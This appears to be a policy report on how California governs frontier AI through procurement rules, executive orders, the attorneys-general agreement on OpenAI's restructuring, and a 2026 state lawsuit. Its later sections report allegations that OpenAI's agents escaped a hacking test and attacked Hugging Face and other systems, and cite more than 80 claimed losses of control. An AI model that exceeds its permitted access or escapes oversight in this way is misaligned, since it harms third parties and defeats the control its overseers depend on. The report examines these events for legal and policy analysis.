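- by March 2024, approved environments for testing AI projects, and an analysis of the threats that generative AI posed to energy infrastructure
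- by July 2024, guidelines on the effects on vulnerable communities, and training for staff
- by January 2025, revised purchasing rules and contract terms

The energy analysis came closest to addressing frontier safety. It had to cover mass-casualty events, and the recommendations that followed had to address how to keep AI systems under effective human control. But the analysis was meant to inform the governor, and it set no conditions for vendors.

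California has carried out most of the purchasing part. Government Technology reported that the first guidelines required agencies to assess the risks of planned purchases and required vendors to disclose any generative AI in them. In May 2024 the state signed agreements with five vendors to test tools for tasks such as reducing traffic congestion and inspecting health facilities. The tools used technology from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to the California Government Operations Agency's *California signs partnerships to utilize GenAI* (2024). The California Department of General Services' *Updated General Provisions to Incorporate GenAI Contract Terms* (2025) introduced the new contract terms on 20 February 2025, a few weeks late.

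The rules rely on agencies to recognise their own risky systems, which they have not always done. California agencies report each year on the high-risk automated systems they use. *California admits using high-risk AI* (Johnson, 2026) found that they listed six in 2026 after listing none the year before, and that they had failed to report some already in use.

### How a purchase works

Suppose a state department wants a chatbot, built on a frontier model, to help staff assess applications for housing aid. The purchase would go roughly like this:

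1. The department's chief information officer completes a risk assessment, which names the model and version and describes the data, the planned use and the safeguards. The chatbot would handle applicants' personal data, so it counts as high-risk.
2. The department consults the California Department of Technology.
3. The department invites bids. Vendors must disclose in writing any generative AI they would supply, or would use themselves in a way that materially affects the work. The state can disqualify a vendor that fails to disclose it, and can reject a bid that carries too much risk.
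4. The department signs a contract with the state's standard AI terms and, for moderate and high risks, a set of special provisions.
5. A contract manager watches for errors, bias and AI that the vendor has not disclosed.

The first step uses the California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025). It rates the damage a security breach could do, the type of data and the system's purpose, and the highest of these ratings sets the overall level. A grammar checker and a customer-service chatbot built on the same frontier model can therefore receive different ratings. The part of the form that sets the level has no question about whether the model could help someone build a weapon or could escape its developer's control.

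The later steps follow the state's contracting manual, the California Department of General Services' *Chapter 2300* (2025). Vendors used to fill in a separate AI factsheet, but the state dropped it in 2025 and now relies on the written notice, according to the department's *Updated Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Procurement Requirements* (2025).

Ordinary office tools get a much lighter review. Under the California Department of Technology's *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process*, a department buying one for a low-risk use keeps the completed risk assessment in its own files and proceeds with the purchase. Cities, counties and state bodies outside the governor's authority are only "encouraged" to assess the risks. This saves time on a tool that summarises public documents, but it means the state may buy thousands of subscriptions to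 a frontier model with almost no central review.

### What the contract requires

California's standard terms for cloud services, the Department of General Services' *Information Technology General Provisions Cloud Computing Services* (2025), make the vendor liable for hallucinations (false or misleading output) that harm the work it delivers. The vendor may not train AI on the state's non-public data without written permission, and it must ensure that the AI is "reasonably well-designed to avoid harmful, offensive, dangerous, and unlawful impact".

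As written, that last duty is broader than anything in SB 53, which lets developers set their own safety standards. But the contract does not define "dangerous" or require a particular test for it, and the duty covers only the AI supplied to the state.

A vendor that discovers a breach of California's data must notify the state within 48 hours and then pay for an audit by an independent firm that the state approves. SB 53 gives developers 24 hours to report a critical safety incident that puts people in imminent danger and 15 days to report any other critical safety incident, and it requires no audit afterwards. California therefore gets later warnings and weaker checks for less urgent failures of the models it buys than for breaches of its data.

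The California Department of Technology's *State Model Generative AI (GenAI) Special Provisions* (2025) add duties for vendors when the risk is moderate or high. Vendors must measure the accuracy, relevance and bias of their training data, and share the results and the data with the state on request. The state can also audit the data. Vendors must mark important AI-generated material so that people can identify it.

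The state can order a vendor to stop supplying AI that the vendor failed to disclose. If the failure to disclose or stop materially affects the system, the work or the state's risk, the state can end the contract for default. The standard terms also include termination for convenience, which normally lets a customer end a contract without proving fault. The state could presumably use that clause to drop a developer after an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, even if SB 53 did not require the developer to report it.

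These rights are weaker when the state buys through an intermediary. Departments can get Claude through Amazon or OpenAI's models through Microsoft, according to the California Department of Technology's *Options for Acquiring GenAI Productivity Tools* (2025). The cloud company is then the contractor, and it may not have the training data that the special provisions entitle the state to inspect. The developer has made no promise to the state unless the cloud company required it to make a matching commitment.

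### Executive Order N-5-26

Newsom's second order calls public purchasing "one of the most powerful tools available to governments to shape market behavior". The California Governor's Office's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) gave two departments 120 days to recommend new certifications, in which vendors would "attest to and explain" their safeguards against three kinds of harm:

- illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent
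- harmful bias in models
- violations of civil rights and liberties, including free speech, voting and protection from unlawful surveillance

The list does not include weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The departments could add them, because the order refers to public safety in general and the list is explicitly not exhaustive. They could, for example, ask frontier developers for a report from one of the independent verifiers that California will start to certify in 2027. Such a condition would give developers a commercial reason to hire a verifier.

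An attestation is only a vendor's own statement, but a company that lies in one to win public money risks losing the contract and facing a fraud claim. How useful the attestations are will depend on how specific the questions are, because a vendor could truthfully attest to having a policy on bias even if that policy does very little.

The order also asked for changes to the rules for excluding state contractors, so that agencies do not hire companies that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. A pending lawsuit would not be enough to exclude a company, and a settlement without a finding of fault probably would not be either.

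The law firm Ropes & Gray called the order "legally modest in its ambition" in *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026). The order calls for recommendations and does not itself change any contract. The recommendations were due on 28 July 2026, but the state does not appear to have published them or adopted any certification.

The state acted faster on the part of the order that promotes AI use. That part told agencies to give employees access to approved tools, and on 29 June Newsom announced an agreement with Anthropic that offers Claude to state agencies at half price per seat, with free training and technical help. Cities and counties get the same discount (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership*, 2026). The state signed a month before the certification recommendations were due,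 so it gave up some of its bargaining power before deciding what to ask for.

### Companies that Washington labels a supply-chain risk

The order also requires California's chief information security officer to review any new federal designation of a company as a supply-chain risk. If the officer finds the designation improper, two departments must issue guidance so that state agencies can "continue to easily procure from that company". The officer may also review other federal purchasing changes and recommend a response.

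The background is a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department. In February 2026, the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to support certain uses of its models in surveillance and weapons, according to Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up*. On 1 May the Pentagon announced AI contracts with seven other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026). By late June a federal judge had blocked the designation, ruling that its purpose was to punish Anthropic rather than protect national security, according to The Next Web (2026).

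Newsom signed his order about a month after the federal designation, but the review covers only "new" designations, so it may not apply to the one that apparently prompted it. California also didn't need the review to buy Claude. The state's chief information officer, Chris Given, said the designation "just didn't come up" in the negotiations. The clause is more useful for reassuring cautious purchasing officers, who might otherwise avoid a company that the federal government has called a danger, though it doesn't address whether the company's models are safe.

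### Other states

Some governors have banned a particular company's AI from government devices. In January 2025 Greg Abbott of Texas barred the chatbot app of DeepSeek, a Chinese frontier developer, and Kathy Hochul of New York and Glenn Youngkin of Virginia followed in February. Their main concern was that the Chinese government could obtain users' data or influence the app's answers. Unlike California's risk assessment, which starts from how an agency plans to use a tool, these bans are based on who supplies it. They are simple to enforce, but DeepSeek cannot get them lifted by making its model safer.

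State contracts suggest that few agencies ask AI vendors for much beyond standard terms. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analysed AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and found that 77% of the provisions were standard boilerplate. Only 5.3% dealt with transparency, 3.0% with cybersecurity, and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. These figures combine the three states, so they do not show whether California's 2025 terms have improved its contracts.

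The federation recommends requiring vendors to provide an AI factsheet as a condition of every contract. California has just abandoned a similar form. The federation also points out that states often share contracts, with one state negotiating terms that others can adopt. Strict AI terms could spread this way without legislation, but so could weak ones, and some contracts last a decade or more.

### Whether purchasing changes frontier models

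Most of California's rules do not touch the way a developer trains or tests a frontier model:

| Rule | What it controls | Effect on how companies build models |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Which tools an agency uses, and for what | None directly |
| Monitoring by contract managers | How an agency checks the output | None directly |
| Limits on training with state data | What a vendor does with the state's information | Small, since it removes one source of data |
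| Marking of AI-generated material | The product the state receives | Some, if the developer builds the marking into the model |
| Access to training data and measures of its quality | What the vendor must record and disclose | Potentially large, but only for moderate and high risks |
| Duty of reasonable design | The AI supplied to the state | Unclear, because the contract sets no tests |
| Certifications under N-5-26 | The vendor's policies and safeguards | None yet |

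Bloomberg Government's commentary on California's Executive Order N-5-26 argued that AI vendors must meet the state's standard or lose a market "they can't afford to walk away from". The law firm Morgan Lewis argued more cautiously in *California Executive Order Expands AI Oversight Through State Procurement* (2026) that the order's certifications could become "de facto regulatory obligations" for companies that want to sell to the state. That may well be true of a small firm whose main customers are public agencies.

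The argument that states can influence AI companies through purchasing is less convincing for frontier developers. The median value was about $1 million among more than 600 state AI contracts from 2023 that the Federation of American Scientists examined. A contract of that size is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company above the $500 million threshold for a large frontier developer, and the leading developers earn many times the threshold. Many of the contracts were also for specialised software rather than frontier models.

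Newsom's office did not announce a total value for the Claude agreement. Even if California bought 200,000 seats at an assumed $20 a month each, it would pay $48 million a year, less than 0.5% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion. A developer might change a document or a product setting for that much money, but would be unlikely to retrain a model or delay a release. The prestige of a state contract and the hope of selling to other governments could add to the state's influence, though neither is easy to measure.

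The discount is not strong evidence of bargaining power either. The General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, lists offers open to any state or local government, including 40% off Claude and 50% off ChatGPT. Those discounts apply to tokens, the units of text a model processes, so they are not directly comparable with California's price per seat. But they show that developers will cut prices for governments that have set no safety conditions.

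There is no public evidence that a developer has changed a model, a usage policy or a safety framework to win business from a state. Private negotiations could have produced such a change, but Newsom's announcement of the Claude agreement mentions only the price, the training and the technical help.

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Defense Department failed to make the company drop its limits on surveillance and weapons, even though the department buys far more than any state and threatened Anthropic's wider business with the supply-chain label. The department then bought from Anthropic's competitors. A large customer may find it easier to choose a developer whose policies it already likes than to change another developer's policies. California could do the same by favouring developers that accept outside checks, but so far it has not made such checks a condition of its purchases.

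## The attorneys general and OpenAI's restructuring

In October 2025, Attorneys General Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's plan to restructure its business and prepare to sell shares to the public. In return, OpenAI accepted about 20 conditions, including one that lets a committee of its nonprofit stop a model's release. They could obtain these terms without an AI law because OpenAI had begun as a charity.

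### Why two states had a say

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which for OpenAI means everyone, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

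California has authority because OpenAI operates and holds assets there. State law makes the attorney general responsible for protecting charitable assets, including those of nonprofits incorporated elsewhere. On 6 December 2024, Bonta's office wrote to OpenAI that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose" (Johnson, *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To A For-Profit Company*).

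By then the nonprofit's most valuable asset was its control of the business. In 2019 OpenAI had created a for-profit subsidiary to attract investors and capped their returns, with any profit above the cap going to the nonprofit. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen estimated that a buyer would have to pay at least $30 billion for control alone, according to The Markup (2025).

Attorneys general had used their charity powers in large conversions before. When nonprofit health care providers in California became for-profit companies in the 1990s, the state made sure that the public kept the value of their assets. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* recounts that the California Wellness Foundation received its money this way. But money could settle only part of the OpenAI case, because even a foundation with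 billions of dollars can't use them to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

### From the first plan to the final deal

Jennings began her review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to convert. Under the plan OpenAI published that December, a public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, but only shareholders can sue if directors neglect that purpose. The attorneys general would have lost nearly all their oversight of the business, because their authority over it came from the nonprofit's control.

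Two campaigns opposed the plan in April 2025. Not For Private Gain, a group that includes a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups, sent an open letter to both attorneys general. A coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations separately petitioned Bonta, accusing OpenAI of violating its charitable trust for years. The San Francisco Foundation published the petition. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus.

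On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new company after all, although it would still remove the caps on profits. Jennings's office attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. The campaigners probably helped too, but unlike the attorneys general, they could not sue on the public's behalf.

The officials then spent months negotiating over money and safety. Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged both attorneys general to reject a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. In September Bonta raised child safety with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, after a lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide (Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025)).

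Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the final deal with the December plan and the earlier structure:

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Deal of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | None beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints the company's directors and can veto safety decisions |
| Mission comes before profit | On all decisions | No | On safety and security decisions |
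| Governance of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No separate right for the nonprofit |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | About $30 billion, according to press reports | 26%, worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years |

### What OpenAI agreed to

California put its terms in a contract, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which both sides signed. Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection with similar terms. The main ones are:

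- **Control.** Only the nonprofit's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission or sell its main assets.
- **Safety decisions.** On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- **Power to stop a release.** The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair cannot sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings.
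- **Independence.** Within a year, a second nonprofit director must also have no seat on the company's board.
- **Notice.** The nonprofit must tell California at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a loss of its special voting rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state.
- **Access.** Senior company staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. The company must also publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission.

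Suppose a new model passes all of OpenAI's tests, but the committee suspects that the tests missed a dangerous ability. SB 53 would allow OpenAI to release the model as long as it followed its own safety framework, but the committee could still stop the release under the 2025 terms. The company's directors could not lawfully object that a competitor would gain customers.

The rule about the mission excludes profit from the decision but does not require caution, since a director could sincerely believe that humanity benefits from getting a powerful model sooner. That argument is somewhat harder to defend under OpenAI's Charter, which the company must publish as the guide to its mission. The Charter promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. Not For Private Gain points out that this promise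 is not in the company's certificate of incorporation and so does not legally bind the company.

### How enforceable the terms are

Bonta can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without his office's consent. The attorneys general also keep their ordinary powers over charities. If the nonprofit's directors let a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons, either attorney general could sue them for breaching their duty to the mission. Members of the public probably could not enforce the memorandum.

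The memorandum sets no fines. A court could order OpenAI to keep a promise, but that would do little about a model already in use. Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring on the condition that OpenAI had given his office accurate and complete information, so he might reopen the matter if it had not. But a judge would probably hesitate to undo the restructuring after investors had put billions of dollars into it.

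Several important terms are also vague or partly secret. The memorandum does not define "safety and security", and it describes the committee's authority by citing a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published. OpenAI's board decides which of its own directors count as independent.

The rule that only the mission counts is especially hard to enforce. A prosecutor would have to show what the directors were thinking, and almost any decision to release a model can be defended as good for humanity. The rule also covers only decisions by the board and the committee, but engineers and managers make most of the choices that determine whether a test is safe.

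The duty to give notice would allow Bonta's office three weeks to study a change, at the nonprofit's expense, and go to court if necessary, but it does not let California veto the change. The memorandum also does not expressly require OpenAI to report safety incidents or to tell the state when the committee stops a model or decides not to, so an official who wants to know has to ask at a meeting or issue a subpoena.

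The nonprofit's control depends on a special class of shares, which its own board may decide to give up. Giving them up would probably count as a change of control, so California would get notice.

### The first year and the break-in at Hugging Face

The committee has used its powers, at least to some extent. In May 2026, Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs it, testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked to delay models and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said the company had not resisted. His testimony is the best evidence that the committee has real influence, though the public does not know which models it delayed, or whether the delays came before or after the restructuring.

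Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed the terms and judged that OpenAI had clearly complied with five of 20 commitments. It presumed compliance with eight more, mostly because there was no public sign of a violation, and called OpenAI potentially noncompliant on three. The group found no evidence that the committee, whose members are all part-time directors, had its own staff.

OpenAI has since met one of the outstanding commitments. On 9 September the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as the second director with no seat on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critique published around the deal's first anniversary, called this "the bare minimum" because nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still serve on both boards.

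The first serious test of the terms came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that they did not need to stop it. After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed its hacking tests three days later.

These were safety decisions in any ordinary sense. If directors approved them to avoid delaying a product, the directors may have broken the rule about the mission. If only employees made them, the directors may not have broken it, but the committee would have to explain why its oversight of OpenAI's safety practices missed the problem. OpenAI has not said whether the committee knew about the earlier warning signs. It had the committee oversee the investigation afterwards, so the committee is partly examining its own work.

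The attorneys general of California and Delaware have both investigated OpenAI following the Hugging Face hack. California's Rob Bonta opened an inquiry in September and said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (Shopifreaks, 2026). He then served a subpoena to learn more about the security of OpenAI's models, according to *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball, 2 October). Delaware has also served a subpoena, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026).

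Neither office appears to have invoked the 2025 terms. The lawsuit that California Attorney General Bonta filed in November relies on other laws, though it names the nonprofit as a defendant. It also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public material. If that is true, the promised meetings did not give Bonta the information he needed, even though the memorandum commits OpenAI to provide "timely information about its operations".

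Bonta may have had an easier case under other laws because he would not have to prove why directors made a decision. The terms could still matter later, because the memorandum does not limit his rights in other litigation.

### Whether the officials conceded too much

Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)). Kolter's testimony weakens that claim, but the overlap between the boards supports it, because directors who serve on both are supposed to supervise themselves. Shareholders can also remove up to a third of the company's directors in any year by a two-thirds vote, so a director who puts safety first could lose their seat.

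The nonprofit's right to more shares creates another conflict. It pays off only if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives the nonprofit a financial reason to prefer fast growth. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this incentive could influence the committee's decisions about releases.

Critics can also fairly question how Bonta used his bargaining power. The first term in the memorandum keeps OpenAI's headquarters in California, which is good for the state's economy but does nothing for safety. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists this term among his achievements.

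Jennings and Bonta could have gone to court to block the restructuring. Winning would have kept the mission above profit in every decision, but they might have lost and secured no conditions at all. The nonprofit's control under the old structure was also weaker in practice than on paper. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, then reinstated him within days under pressure from employees and investors.

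Defenders of the attorneys general can point out that these officials won conditions that no US AI statute contains. None of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois requires a developer to have a body that can stop a release. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI published a second, weaker framework in May 2026 to comply with California's SB 53. The committee's power to stop a release does not depend on either framework, so OpenAI cannot reduce that power by promising less in them.

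That advantage is limited because the committee consists of OpenAI's own directors. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general ask a court to stop an unreasonably dangerous release by any large developer. Under the 2025 terms, the attorneys general mostly have to rely on the committee to act, though they can sue if it fails in its duty.

The two attorneys general strengthened oversight of OpenAI compared with its December 2024 plan by restoring a safety veto that the company had proposed to abandon. However, they allowed OpenAI to weaken the commitments it had under its earlier structure. Not For Private Gain calls the result a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan but still contrary to the charitable mission.

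Other states cannot easily copy the approach. No charity controls Anthropic, Google, Meta or SpaceXAI, so an attorney general has no similar power over how those companies make safety decisions. Even with OpenAI, the officials had the most influence before the restructuring, when the company wanted something from them.

The attorneys general may have another chance to seek clearer terms when OpenAI sells shares to the public, reportedly in 2027 or sooner. A coalition of advocacy groups has asked Bonta to revisit the memorandum before then, according to the Economic Security Project. He cannot rewrite it alone, and an ordinary share sale might not trigger the 21-day notice. But investors will want to know whether the state accepts the company's structure, which gives him a reason to ask for changes such as a duty to report incidents and paid staff for the committee.

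## State lawsuits against AI developers

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face and the way it tests its models. He wants a court to order changes inside the company, a remedy that SB 53 does not allow. Florida and eight other states had already sued OpenAI that year over harm to ChatGPT users.

### What happened at Hugging Face

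In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped during a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. The California Attorney General says hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

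The two sides therefore agree on the main event but dispute what OpenAI knew beforehand, whether it misled the public and whether its precautions were good enough. No court has ruled on these questions. Bonta makes his factual allegations "based on information and belief", a standard legal phrase meaning that the state believes them but does not claim first-hand knowledge.

In the complaint, the California Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases, but it allegedly left them out or removed them while training and testing new ones. Over several weeks, it then allegedly "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' systems. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

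Much of the case could depend on whether OpenAI ignored warning signs or failed to notice them. Failing to notice them would be careless, but Bonta accuses the company of acting "knowingly", so he will need logs, messages or testimony that show who saw what, and when.

He also alleges that OpenAI and others have since found similar attacks. The targets included code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases of health records. In another case, the agents compromised OpenAI's internal systems.

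### The investigation and the 80 incidents

Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). An investigative subpoena orders a company to hand over information before anyone has sued it. If the company refuses, the state can ask a judge to enforce the order.

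The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI allegedly sent the office public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents only in general terms. OpenAI says publicly that it has engaged "constructively" with the office.

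The figure of 80 is hard to interpret because the introduction to the complaint neither defines a loss of control nor dates the incidents. The total might include both an agent that opened a forbidden web page and one that attacked another company. Incidents before July would help to show that OpenAI should have expected the attack, while later ones would suggest that the danger continues. Nobody outside the company can sort the incidents by severity or date without the details that OpenAI allegedly withheld.

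Bonta sued OpenAI about seven weeks after serving the subpoena, rather than asking a judge to enforce it and waiting for the documents. The lawsuit lets the state's lawyers question OpenAI's employees under oath and demand internal records, and a judge can penalise the company if it withholds them. OpenAI will probably ask to keep much of this material confidential, but the state would still see it.

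### Public nuisance

California's Civil Code defines a nuisance broadly, as anything that injures health or interferes with people's enjoyment of life or property. It becomes a public nuisance when it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once, like a factory whose fumes drift over a town. The state would have to prove four things:

- OpenAI created a harmful condition, or helped to create it
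- the condition affects a considerable number of people
- the interference with their rights is substantial, and unreasonable when weighed against the usefulness of OpenAI's work
- OpenAI's conduct was a substantial cause of it

The second point may be the hardest. The alleged nuisance is OpenAI's insecure testing, but the July attack hit one company, and most Californians lost nothing. California Attorney General Bonta answers that a future loss of control could endanger almost any product or service that relies on a computer or an internet connection. He adds that the danger already burdens the public. He begins his announcement of the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), by arguing that the public should not have to "bear the cost" of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments.

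Courts can act against a nuisance before it injures anyone, as they do with fire hazards. But the danger has to be real and not merely conceivable, so the state will need evidence of how likely another escape is and how much damage it could do.

Judges also disagree about how far nuisance law extends beyond land and pollution. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld a judgment against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 a California trial judge rejected a nuisance claim against opioid manufacturers, and the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment.

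Bonta's case is simpler than the opioid cases in one respect, because OpenAI ran the tests itself, while doctors, pharmacies and patients all stood between the drug companies and the harm. OpenAI could still argue that nobody could have predicted what the agents would do, which is why Bonta emphasizes the earlier warning signs.

If the state wins, the court can order abatement, which means removing the danger. The lead paint companies had to pay for inspecting and repairing homes. A judge could order OpenAI to isolate its tests better, monitor them continuously, admit outside inspectors or suspend the riskiest experiments until it had done so. The order would have to be specific enough for the company to know whether it was complying, so the judge would depend heavily on expert witnesses.

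### The Unfair Competition Law

The second legal basis is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Despite its name, the state doesn't have to show that a competitor suffered. Each of the three words supports a separate claim:

- A practice is **fraudulent** if it is likely to deceive the public. When the attorney general sues, he does not have to prove that anyone relied on a false statement or lost money because of it.
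- A practice is **unlawful** if it breaks some other law. The state can then use this one to seek an injunction and penalties.
- A practice is **unfair** if, roughly, it does more harm than good or offends an established public policy. California courts have not settled on one test for consumer cases.

Deception is probably the easiest of the three to prove. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in test environments strong enough to contain them. The state can compare each statement with what OpenAI's staff knew when the company made it. A claim of constant oversight is easier to disprove than a general promise to take safety seriously, which a court might dismiss as opinion.

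OpenAI might argue that statements about research safety are not advertising and that free speech protects them. Nike made a similar argument when an activist sued it under the same law over its public defence of working conditions in its suppliers' factories. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court ruled against Nike. It held that a company's factual statements about its own operations can be commercial speech, which a state may punish if it is misleading.

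California's attorney general is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible, as Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. The defendants are OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its main company. The total depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted about 80 losses of control, each defendant would owe at most around $200,000. If it instead counted every person who received a misleading statement, and a million people had, each could owe up to $2.5 billion.

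California courts have sometimes counted violations broadly. In the state's lawsuit against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the courts counted each misleading communication as a separate violation, and the penalties still came to $302 million after an appeal in 2022.

Bonta also wants OpenAI to repay money that people and organisations lost and, as Boone notes, to give up profits from the risky practices. Both amounts would be hard to calculate because ChatGPT subscribers paid for a released product, not for the experiments behind the next one. An injunction would therefore do more for safety than any of the payments.

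### Why the case does not rest on SB 53

SB 53 does not appear in the complaint's caption or introduction, although California passed it to govern companies like OpenAI. The law did not fit the facts well. The state's emergency office had already decided that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack, which left two other claims available.

Under SB 53, Bonta could have accused OpenAI of breaking its published safety framework or of making a false statement about catastrophic risk. His allegation that the company disregarded "its own internal policies" is close to the first claim, but SB 53 enforces only the published framework, and OpenAI had called that framework's wording ambiguous in an earlier dispute. For the second claim, SB 53 counts only risks of mass casualties or enormous damage as catastrophic and excuses reasonable mistakes made in good faith, while the Unfair Competition Law has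 neither limit.

SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million for a single violation, equal to the penalties for 400 violations at $2,500 each. But a fine would not require OpenAI to change how it tests.

The state could still use SB 53 in the case. A proven violation might also count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law, whose remedies are normally available in addition to those in other statutes. OpenAI might reply that legislators gave SB 53 its own penalty and meant it to be the only one.

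OpenAI could also use SB 53 as a defence, arguing that legislators chose to let developers write their own safety standards and that a judge should not impose stricter ones. Two rules of California law give this argument some basis. A practice that a statute permits is not unfair competition, as the state's Supreme Court held in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), and something done under the express authority of a statute is not a nuisance. But SB 53 does not permit insecure testing, and a statute does not permit a practice merely by failing to prohibit it. The defence is therefore legally weak, though it might appeal to a judge who does not want to design rules for AI laboratories.

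The governor's proposal to widen the definition of incidents would have required OpenAI to report the attack. It would not by itself have required safer testing beforehand, so an attorney general might still have needed to use the older laws.

### OpenAI's reply and the other laboratories

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. In a statement quoted by Smalley, the company said it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the organisations affected, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing further cases.

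He is right that other companies have had similar problems. Anthropic and Meta have also admitted that their agents reached the open internet and took dangerous and unlawful actions, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026), but Bonta has not sued either company.

In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated four days before Bonta's suit, four advocacy groups accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies of violating the same California statute. Their lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, is a former attorney general of New Jersey. Their examples include a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police and an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library. Their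 case covers more companies than Bonta's but is harder to bring, because private plaintiffs must normally show that they lost money or property. They also cannot collect civil penalties.

Defendants rarely succeed by arguing that they were singled out. A prosecutor can start with the worst case, and one involving a sustained attack on another company is a reasonable choice. The argument may even help the state, since a danger that every laboratory has found is hard to call unforeseeable. The Illinois office claims that the industry had known about such behaviour for years. It blames reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for reaching its goal and can teach it to take reckless shortcuts.

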